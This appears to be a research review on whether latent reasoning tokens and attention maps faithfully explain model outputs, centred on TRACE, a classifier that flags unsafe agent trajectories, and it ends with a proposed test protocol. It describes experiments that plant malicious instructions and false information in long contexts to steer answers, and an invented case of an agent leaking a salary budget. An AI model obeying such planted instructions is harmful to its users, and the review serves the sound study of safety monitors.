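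The puzzle model scored only 33% with its own latent tokens, about the same as the placeholder model's 34%. It had learned to use good latent tokens but couldn't produce them. The ones it generated for different puzzles were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 means the same direction). Swapping latent tokens that are nearly the same can't change much, even in a model that depends on them, so researchers who report that a swap had no effect should also report how different the donors' latent tokens were.

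TRACE's swap result would be easier to interpret alongside a placeholder model that gives the same frozen Reader 16 learned vectors that are identical for every trajectory. If this model scored about 82% on Pre-Ex-Bench, as TRACE did with swapped latent tokens, the loss of trajectory-specific information could explain the whole drop. If it scored clearly higher, the swap must have misled or disrupted the Reader as well.

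### Swapping one intermediate result

The clearest evidence that latent tokens can carry a reasoning step comes from Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*. They trained a small transformer, with three layers and six latent tokens, by a method called CODI, which condenses written reasoning into latent tokens. Its task was to take three numbers and compute

s₂ = x₁x₂ + 1, then s₃ = s₂x₃ + 1

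keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 7 and 4, the intermediate result s₂ is 22 and the answer is 89, which leaves 39. For 5, 2 and 4, the intermediate result is 11 and the answer is 45.

Liang and Pan used pairs of problems like these two, which have the same last number but different intermediate results. While the model worked on the first problem, they replaced its hidden state at one position with the state from the second. If that position carries the intermediate result, the answer should change from 39 to 45.

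In a separate experiment, the answer position could attend to only one position among the latent tokens and their start and end markers. The table shows both results for selected positions.

| Position | Swap produces the donor's answer (%) | Accuracy with only this position open (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 90.1 | 4.9 |
| Latent token 1 | 80.1 | 87 |
| Latent token 2 | 71.5 | 97 |
| Latent token 5 | 0.5 | 47 |
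| Latent token 6 | 0 | 28 |
| End marker | 0 | 4 |

If the swap had only broken the model and made it pick at random from the 50 possible answers, the model would have given the donor's answer about 2% of the time. Swaps at the early positions produced the donor's answer in most cases, so they must have transferred the intermediate result.

The two columns differ because the model computes each latent token from what came before. The answer position can get almost nothing directly from the start marker, but changing the marker affects all six latent tokens. By latent token 5, a swap has almost no effect, because the earlier positions still hold the original result. Yet the model reaches 47% accuracy using this position alone, so the position holds a usable copy of the result. As with backup heads, replacing one copy at a time can make each look unimportant.

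Liang and Pan also found an attention map that correctly suggested how an input number reached the answer, but they needed an intervention to confirm it. In several heads, the answer position attended strongly to the last input number, which suggested that the model took this number directly from the input. To check, they changed that number and then restored the original hidden states at different positions. Restoring them at the latent tokens never recovered the right answer, while restoring them at the answer position after the second layer always did.

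These patterns depended on the task. When the divisor was a prime number such as 41, accuracy dropped sharply and Liang and Pan could no longer read the intermediate result from the latent tokens. They attribute this to how much information the model has to retain. With a divisor of 50, multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible remainders, so most differences between earlier inputs disappear, whereas every earlier input continues to matter when the divisor is prime.

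The pattern by position may not hold for TRACE either, because its latent tokens don't form a chain of successive inputs and the last one is probably also the readout.

### Differences between tasks

Latent tokens had much less influence in larger models tested on knowledge questions. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, trained four language models to reason with five latent tokens using a method called COCONUT. They then swapped the latent tokens between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. For comparison, they did the same with written reasoning. The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct before and after the swap, and the percentage that changed.

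| Model | Accuracy, latent swap | Answers changed | Accuracy, written swap | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 60.9 → 61.0 | 17.9 | 62.8 → 43.4 | 52.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 39.7 → 40.6 | 7.8 | 75.2 → 25.3 | 73.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.3 → 69.9 | 11.4 | 75.2 → 37.3 | 62.3 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 74.4 → 71.0 | 23.1 | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.9 |

The latent tokens did affect some answers. Replacing them changed nearly 18% of Llama 3 8B's answers, but about as many became right as became wrong, so accuracy stayed the same and would not reveal the effect on its own.

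The choice of task may explain why the latent tokens contributed so little. Zhang and colleagues trained the models on ProntoQA, a set of logic problems, and what the models learned to do with latent tokens there may be of little use in an exam that mostly tests knowledge. The comparison with written reasoning is also uneven, because reasoning copied from another question may end by naming an answer, which the model can repeat.

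Arithmetic seems to depend more on latent steps. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one latent token at a time to zero in COCONUT and CODI models. In several of the models, this changed 10% to 20% or more of the answers to school maths problems, but mostly under 10% of the answers to commonsense questions. The models were also more sensitive at some steps than at others, and those built on stronger language models changed fewer answers. The answer format could explain part of the gap between tasks, because a small disturbance can turn one number into any other, while a multiple-choice answer has only a few alternatives.

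In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) ended the latent steps early to see how many the model needed. According to Viveiros and colleagues, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that most or all of the steps were unnecessary on logic problems but played a larger role in mathematics. They also found evidence that these models' gains can come from how they were trained rather than from the extra steps at test time. A model with latent tokens can therefore outperform one without them even if it doesn't use them when it answers, so TRACE's lead over its baselines is not evidence that its latent tokens carry any information.

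Even in mathematics, the content of the latent tokens may matter little. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, transplanted the whole latent sequence from one problem into another, and only 2.5% of answers changed. Removing the sequence changed 10.7%, and transplanting written reasoning changed 95.0%. They nevertheless conclude that the latent transplant transfers a reasoning plan, because 48.3% of latent transplants were "directional", compared with 30.0% of written ones. They don't define "directional" precisely. If it means that the donor problem's answer became more likely, we would expect about half by chance. The low rate of changed answers better supports the view that these models solved the problem without needing the plan.

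Liang and Pan's swap worked far better, probably because of their choice of donors and task. Their donor problem had the same last number as the recipient, so its intermediate result fitted directly into the recipient's remaining calculation. A plan for an unrelated word problem doesn't fit in this way, and a large model can still work out the answer from the question.

Chang and colleagues changed more answers, 24.1%, by moving an early latent token one small step in the direction that made the right answer more likely. This shows that latent tokens can affect the answer. But because the edit relied on knowing the right answer, the result doesn't show what the tokens contributed before the edit.

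### Realistic and harsh replacements

Replacing a model's latent tokens with unrealistic values can sharply lower its score even when realistic replacements barely change it. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this result for Mirage, a vision-language model tested on planning routes around obstacles. The second-stage version scored 77.0% with its own latent tokens and 76.2% with random noise that matched their mean and spread. With values close to zero, its output became repetitive, which lowered its score to 35.5%.

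*CALR* (2026) reports an even larger contrast in Render-of-Thought, a model that uses latent tokens in place of written reasoning. The table compares these two models with two from Viveiros and colleagues. GQA is a benchmark of questions about pictures.

| Model and test | Original latents (%) | Realistic replacement (%) | Harsh replacement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Render-of-Thought | 43 | 42 (another problem's) | 1 (random or deleted) |
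| Monet SFT on GQA | 70.2 | 69.8 (unrelated crop) | 33.1 (skipped) |
| Mirage on planning | 77.0 | 76.2 (matched noise) | 35.5 (near zero) |
| LanteRn with masked pictures | 75, from oracle latents | 61 (unrelated crop) | 59 (zeros) |

The realistic replacements show that only the masked LanteRn depends on what its latent tokens contain, although the last column alone would suggest that all four models do. The other three need acceptable vectors in the latent positions, but these can come from a different question. In Render-of-Thought, accuracy stayed at 43% even with one constant vector for every problem. The model also gave its latent tokens a substantial share of attention, so here too, attention didn't indicate that their specific content mattered.

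A fall in accuracy after a harsh replacement may therefore be an off-distribution failure. Unchanged accuracy is easier to interpret. If a model does just as well after its latent tokens lose all relevant content, it didn't need that content to reach that accuracy, however unnatural the replacement was. As in blocking experiments, it may still have used the content when it was there. Render-of-Thought also shows that a model can need the latent token positions without needing their usual content.

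What counts as realistic varies between models and even between benchmarks. Matching the noise to the original mean and spread was enough for Mirage, but not for Render-of-Thought, which failed with random vectors of the original length. Skipping the latent tokens more than halved Monet SFT's accuracy on GQA but did not reduce it on VisCoT. Researchers therefore need to try several replacements.

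Replacement tests also need to distinguish missing answers from wrong ones. Monet RL sometimes stopped without answering after a replacement, so Viveiros and colleagues added the start of a final sentence and let the model complete it. Otherwise, they would have counted missing answers as wrong and overestimated how much the model depended on its latent tokens.

Comparisons with written reasoning need similar care. Li, Chen and colleagues replaced all of Monet's latent tokens with a single fixed vector, and its accuracy on V\* rose from 82.7% to 83.3%, a difference of one question. In their own model, which reasons in words, accuracy fell from 85.9% to 22.5% when they had another model rewrite the reasoning so that it led to a wrong conclusion. A misleading text is a much stronger intervention than an uninformative vector, so the gap exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of reasoning.

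TRACE lost accuracy even though its swap used real latent tokens, so it behaved more like the masked LanteRn than like Monet or Render-of-Thought. The Reader receives the full trajectory, so it could have bypassed the latent tokens just as the vision-language models do. A difference in training may explain why it relied on them. When Viveiros and colleagues retrained LanteRn, they updated the language model itself, which could learn to answer directly from the picture. Hong and colleagues kept the Reader's backbone frozen, so training could improve the verdicts mainly by changing what the Compressor put into the latent tokens. Retraining TRACE with the Reader unfrozen and repeating the swap would test this explanation. If accuracy then dropped much less, the freeze would largely explain TRACE's dependence on its latent tokens.

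## Finding which parts of the trajectory drive the verdict

The swap and shuffle leave every word of the trajectory in place, so they can't test the token claim that the highlighted passages drove TRACE's verdict. Testing that claim requires editing the trajectory and measuring how the unsafe probability changes. Researchers have run tests of this kind on question answering, chatbots and retrieval systems, and some have compared the results with attention weights.

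### Removing steps and keeping steps

Let f(x) be the unsafe probability for a trajectory x, and let R be the highlighted steps. One test removes R and the other removes everything else:

necessity(R) = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency gap(R) = f(x) − f(R alone)

If the highlighted steps drove the verdict, the first number should be large and the second close to zero. A map that highlights the whole record always passes both tests, so researchers have to fix the size of R in advance, for example at 15% of the words.

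*DocAttriBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about document pages, gives a clean example. When the researchers masked everything on the page except the evidence for the answer, the average log-likelihood of an answer token in Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose slightly, by 0.061. When they masked only the evidence, it fell by 0.914, which makes each answer token about 60% less likely. The likelihood fell in 98.8% of cases. A second model gave similar results, with a rise of 0.107 and a fall of 0.714.

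### Two steps that are unsafe only together

An unsafe trajectory can be harder to test than a document page because its steps may interact. In an invented ten-step example, an agent manages an office's mailing lists. In step 3, it adds an outside consultant to the "planning" list to share meeting notes with them. In step 8, it sends the salary budget to "planning", whose other members all work in finance. Each step would be routine without the other, but together they send the budget to the consultant. The other eight steps only book rooms and answer calendar questions.

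| Edit | Unsafe probability | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | |
| Step 3 removed | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| Step 8 removed | 0.08 | 0.86 |
| Steps 3 and 8 removed | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Only step 3 kept | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Only step 8 kept | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| Only steps 3 and 8 kept | 0.90 | 0.04 |

An auditor who removes one step at a time would think there were two separate violations, each worth more than 0.8, while one who keeps one step at a time would think neither step matters. Only the tests on the pair describe the steps correctly. The interaction is 0.89 − 0.82 − 0.86 = −0.79, whereas the backup heads described earlier had a positive interaction of 0.52.

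The Shapley value, a standard way to divide the credit, averages the effect of adding a step over every order in which the steps could be added. With the other eight steps in place, step 3 adds 0.03 if it comes before step 8 and 0.82 if it comes after, an average of 0.425. Step 8 adds 0.07 if it comes before step 3 and 0.86 if it comes after, an average of 0.465. The two values sum to the joint effect of 0.89, but two unrelated violations could receive the same scores. The exact calculation requires evaluating every subset of steps. Ten steps have 1,024 subsets, and the 49 tool calls of an average ATBench-Pro trajectory have about 560 trillion, so researchers have to sample.

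Repeated evidence causes the opposite error. Suppose step 6 prints the members of "planning", including the consultant's outside address. Removing step 3 might lower the probability only to 0.92 and removing step 6 only to 0.93, while removing both lowers it to 0.12. Someone who removed only one step at a time might conclude that the consultant's membership was irrelevant. Agent records probably contain many such copies, since agents often quote earlier tool outputs.

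Finding all the copies is difficult. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tested a simple rule on long documents: mask every block of text containing the key string. This masked 3.1 times as much area as a more selective procedure that checked candidate blocks. Only 27.5% of the extra blocks overlapped a confirmed copy, compared with 60.6% for the selective procedure. Masking random blocks of the same area isn't a complete control, because they don't share the string and its surrounding context.

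Real benchmarks contain interacting steps too. In one trajectory from Li and colleagues' ATBench, the agent creates a reusable group identifier while setting up support. A later request leads it to use that identifier for a high-impact removal without asking for confirmation. If a researcher deleted the setup, the record would no longer show where the identifier came from, and a classifier might react to that gap.

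### Edited trajectories as off-distribution inputs

That gap illustrates the main objection to deletion tests. TRACE learned from complete trajectories, so its verdict on a damaged one may say little about how it judged the original. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, include this concern in their definition of faithfulness, which has two conditions:

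- **Agreement:** the explanation's scores predict the effects of a chosen family of interventions, within a tolerance ξ.
- **Validity:** the model's training covered the altered states that those interventions produce.

Agreement requires |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ, where Δ is the observed change in the output score and Δ̂ is the change the explanation predicts. In the mailing-list example, removing step 3 lowers the log-odds of "unsafe" by 4.7, and removing step 8 lowers them by 5.2. An explanation that uses these drops as its scores is exactly right for single deletions. But it predicts a drop of 9.9 when both steps are removed, and the actual drop is 5.7. The same scores can therefore be faithful for one family of edits and unfaithful for another.

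An attention map doesn't predict how much each step affects the verdict, so it can't meet the agreement condition until someone adds a rule for turning attention weights into expected effects. Researchers can still check whether the weights rank the steps correctly by effect.

Madsen and colleagues keep masked inputs valid by training their model to fill in masked tokens, so inputs with missing tokens resemble its training data. Hong and colleagues could similarly mask random steps while training TRACE, but they would have to relabel the masked copies. Otherwise, a copy of the mailing-list trajectory without step 3 would still be labelled unsafe, and TRACE would learn to flag step 8 alone. The results would also describe the retrained classifier, not the one that produced the published map.

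Without retraining, researchers can make the edits more realistic. They could change step 3 so that the agent adds a finance employee to the list, rather than deleting the step, which keeps the record coherent and about the same length. There is a little evidence on how much this helps. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, planted irrelevant sentences in maths problems and checked which methods credited the relevant ones. One method overwrote sentences with end-of-text markers, and another filled in words predicted by a second language model. Across four models, the share of relevant sentences that received roughly equal credit ranged from 0.19 to 0.26 for the markers and from 0.20 to 0.31 for the predicted words, so the more natural replacements helped only slightly.

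Matched random deletions address a different part of the objection by showing how much damage any edit of that size does. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) deletes 15% of the user's words from conversations that end with a chatbot responding unsafely, then replays the conversations. Deleting the words its method selected made 55.8% of the conversations safe according to one judge and 70.4% according to another. Deleting the same number of random words made 27.4% and 27.6% safe, so much of the effect did not depend on which words were deleted. A stricter control deletes spans of the same lengths from random places within the selected turns, which tests whether the method found the right words or only the right turns.

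### Controlling how much text remains

Comparisons between explanation methods can also go wrong if the methods leave different amounts of text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in a pair of existing measures. Those measures keep each word's embedding with a probability equal to its score and otherwise set it to zero. They then compare the resulting change in the model's output, Δ, with the change when every embedding is zero, Δ₀:

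soft sufficiency = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ) / Δ₀

The matching necessity measure removes words with those probabilities and divides the change by Δ₀.

On film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while last-layer attention kept 17. Random scores contain no information about the model, but they did better on sufficiency (0.132 versus 0.052 for attention) because they kept more of the review.

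Huang and Chan's remedy is to raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of words. If four words have scores of 0.81, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.01, their average is 0.335. For a target average of 0.5, α is 0.5 and the scores become 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. The order of the scores stays the same, but every method keeps half of the words on average. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarise the curve by the area under it.

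With this control, last-layer attention did better than random scores on sufficiency for all five datasets in both models tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On necessity, it did better in only seven of the ten comparisons. Its necessity scores averaged 0.768 in Llama, against 0.779 for random scores, and 0.507 in Mistral, against 0.499. The lower average in Llama comes from one dataset with unusually large values, where attention scored 1.574 against 1.888. On the other four datasets it averaged 0.567 against 0.502, so attention was probably slightly better than chance. These are the most relevant figures for TRACE's map, which also comes from the final layer.

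The control equalises the amount of text, but a sentence with half of its embeddings set to zero is still unlike anything in training, as Huang and Chan acknowledge. They also describe a version that holds all attention weights at their original values while the embeddings change, which measures what the words contribute through those weights. In the ordinary version, the attention weights can also change when a word is removed.

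### Learning which heads to trust

AT2, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, supplies the missing rule for turning attention into predicted effects. It gives each source, such as a sentence, the score

score(i) = Σ θₗₕ aₗₕ(i)

where aₗₕ(i) is the attention that head h in layer l gives to source i, and θₗₕ is a learned coefficient for that head. Plain averaging is the special case in which all the coefficients are equal.

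To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues made 32 versions of each of 2,000 examples, hiding about half of the sources in each version by blocking attention to them in every layer and head. They recorded how likely the model was to produce its original output and fitted the coefficients so that the total score of the remaining sources tracked that likelihood. This takes 64,000 runs of the model but only has to be done once. Scoring a new text then takes less than half the time of a single run.

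On 400 new examples from each of several datasets, AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and a gradient method on two measures. The first was the drop in the output's log-probability after removing the five highest-scoring sources. The second was the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects over many random deletions, which is a form of the agreement test.

Averaged attention did especially badly in the model Phi-3.5-mini. One example question asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head attended to the three distances in the text, 27, 21 and 25 yards, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words. Averaged over all heads, attention was highest on a seemingly arbitrary token.

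AT2 adds up a separate score for each step, so it can't represent interactions between steps. The best additive fit to the four combinations of steps 3 and 8 gives them effects of 0.425 and 0.465, the same as their Shapley values. With both steps present, this fit predicts an unsafe probability of 0.74, but the true value is 0.94. With only step 3 or only step 8 missing, it predicts 0.32 and 0.28, but the true values are 0.12 and 0.08. Both steps would rank highly, but their scores wouldn't show that each has a large effect only when the other is present.

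### Tracing outputs to planted passages

Planting evidence allows a more direct check, because researchers know where it is. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) inserted malicious passages into long contexts and tried to trace the model's output back to them. In three datasets, each context was more than 10,000 words long and contained five copies of an instruction to give a particular wrong answer. In three others, they planted false information that supported a wrong answer.

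AttnTrace improves on averaged attention in two ways. It averages attention over only the five most-attended tokens in each passage, because attention within a passage tends to concentrate on a few tokens, such as full stops. It also repeats the calculation on 30 random selections of 40% of the passages. This helps when several passages support the same output, because attention is split among them. If five tokens have identical keys, for instance, none of them can get more than a fifth of a head's attention.

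Each method picked five passages. The table shows what share of them contained planted text, as a range across the three datasets of each kind.

| Method | Planted instructions | Planted false information |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one passage at a time | 0.17–0.21 | 0.24–0.34 |
| Keep one passage at a time | 0.94–0.98 | 0.74–0.87 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.68–0.79 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Averaged attention | 0.72–0.81 | 0.75–0.87 |
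| AT2 | 0.86–0.95 | 0.60–0.66 |
| AttnTrace | 0.96–0.99 | 0.89–0.96 |

Removing one passage at a time did very badly, probably because the remaining copies of the passage still produced the same answer. So low correlations between attention and single-deletion scores, like those Jain and Wallace reported in 2019, don't always count against attention. AT2 did better than averaged attention on planted instructions but worse on false information. Wang, Geng and colleagues suggest that the attention heads AT2 learns to weight heavily may depend on the task.

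They also tested whether the passages AttnTrace ranked highest were necessary for the attack. With three planted instructions, the attack succeeded 77% of the time. Removing the five highest-ranked passages reduced that to 1%, close to the 0% without any attack. In another experiment, two passages produced the wrong answer only in combination, and AttnTrace's top five included 98% to 99% of these passages. Attention scores can evidently be used to find interacting passages, although they don't identify them as a pair.

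Recovering planted passages may not show how a model reached its answer. GPT-5's attention weights aren't public, so Wang, Geng and colleagues traced its answers with weights from Llama-3.1-8B. They recovered 92% of the planted passages, almost the same as the 93% for Llama's own answers. Llama's attention can't be a record of how GPT-5 reached its answers, so a good score on planted evidence may mean only that the method finds passages likely to cause a given output, which any capable model might do.

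### Attribution for agent trajectories

Several attribution methods exist for agent records, but most explain the agent's behaviour rather than a classifier's verdict. *AgentDoG* (2026), which introduced a family of safety classifiers, includes a module based on *The Why Behind the Action* (2026). The module first finds the important steps by tracking how the likelihood of the agent's action changes as the record grows. It then alters sentences within those steps to find which ones matter. *AgentDoG* evaluates the module through qualitative case studies, which are better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

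An explanation of the agent's action can differ from an explanation of the classifier's verdict. In the mailing-list example, the agent sent the budget because someone asked it to, and it might have done the same if the consultant had never joined the list. The explanation of the unsafe verdict would have to include step 3 as well as the request.

*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) explains a specific quantity, a model's preference for the action the agent took over a contrasting one, such as following the safety constraints. It gives the model the record and both options, then averages the preference over both orders of the options to remove any bias towards the label A or B. For a classifier, the equivalent quantity is the log-odds of "unsafe" against "safe".

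*Tokengeist* (2026) uses averaged attention and AT2 to trace chains of influence through a conversation. On a dataset whose annotated chains average 3.6 links, accuracy rose sharply as the method traced up to four links, then levelled off. On another dataset, whose chains average 6.9 links, accuracy levelled off at about eight. Tracing only one link back, as a single attention map does, missed much of the annotated history.

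Benchmarks now also label individual steps. *HINTBench* (2026) marks one or more risky steps in each unsafe trajectory. *StepSafe* (2026) distinguishes the first action that reveals an unsafe course, the first action that is itself unsafe, and the point where harm occurs. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) labels the main cause of an agent's action, which may be in its memory, the user's instructions or a tool. Like any human-made labels, these can only test whether an attention map is plausible.

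### A protocol for TRACE's published map

A first experiment could use the trajectory in the published map. Each of the four kinds of highlighted passage can be replaced or left alone, which gives 2⁴ = 16 versions, few enough to test them all. If replacing the attack terms alone changed the verdict to safe, and replacing the other three kinds together changed almost nothing, TRACE's verdict would not have depended on evidence from several stages of the conversation, even though the map highlights several stages.

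A general test needs many trajectories. Pre-Ex-Bench is a good source, because Hong and colleagues explain that its builders start with harmless trajectories and inject labelled risks into them, so the location of the risk should be recoverable. A suitable sample would be 200 trajectories with one risky step and 200 with two steps that are unsafe only together, all correctly flagged by TRACE. With 200 trajectories, a percentage has a margin of error of at most 7 points. The researchers would choose the sample before looking at any maps, then proceed as follows:

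1. **Select the steps.** Total the readout's final-layer attention for each step, leave out the first token as a likely sink, and take the highest-ranked steps until they contain 15% of the words.
2. **Edit the trajectory.** Replace the selected steps with harmless ones of the same type and length. In a second version, keep the selected steps and replace all the others. Someone who hasn't seen the map should write the replacements.
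3. **Run all of TRACE again.** The Compressor must process the edited text, or the latent tokens will still carry the original evidence.
4. **Add random controls.** Make the same two edits for 20 random selections, matched for length, speaker and position in the record.
5. **Add informed rivals.** Repeat the edits for steps chosen by the unmodified Qwen3-8B's attention, and for steps that another language model picks as the most dangerous.

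Testing 23 selections with two edits each on 400 trajectories takes 18,400 runs of TRACE. The informed rivals matter because replacing a dangerous step makes the trajectory safer, and any good classifier should respond to that. If the rivals do as well as TRACE's map, the map may have found the right steps, but a reader could learn as much without it.

The two edits have four possible outcomes, each judged against the random controls.

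| Replacing the selected steps | Keeping only the selected steps | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes more verdicts | Preserves more verdicts | The selected steps drove the verdict |
| Changes more verdicts | No better than random | They were necessary but needed other steps |
| No better than random | Preserves more verdicts | Other steps contain the same evidence |
| No better than random | No better than random | The token claim is wrong |

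"No better than random" needs to be defined in advance, for example as a 95% interval for the advantage that lies entirely below 10 percentage points. An interval that includes both 0 and 20 would only show that the sample was too small. The result in the last row would refute the claim that the highlighted steps generally drive TRACE's verdicts, at least for maps drawn this way.

The protocol can still favour a map that only highlights whatever looks dangerous. To rule this out, researchers could train a copy of TRACE on records in which an innocuous file name appears in most of the unsafe trajectories and none of the safe ones. If adding that name to safe trajectories then made the copy flag them, the name would be causing those verdicts, and a faithful map would highlight it rather than only the alarming words.
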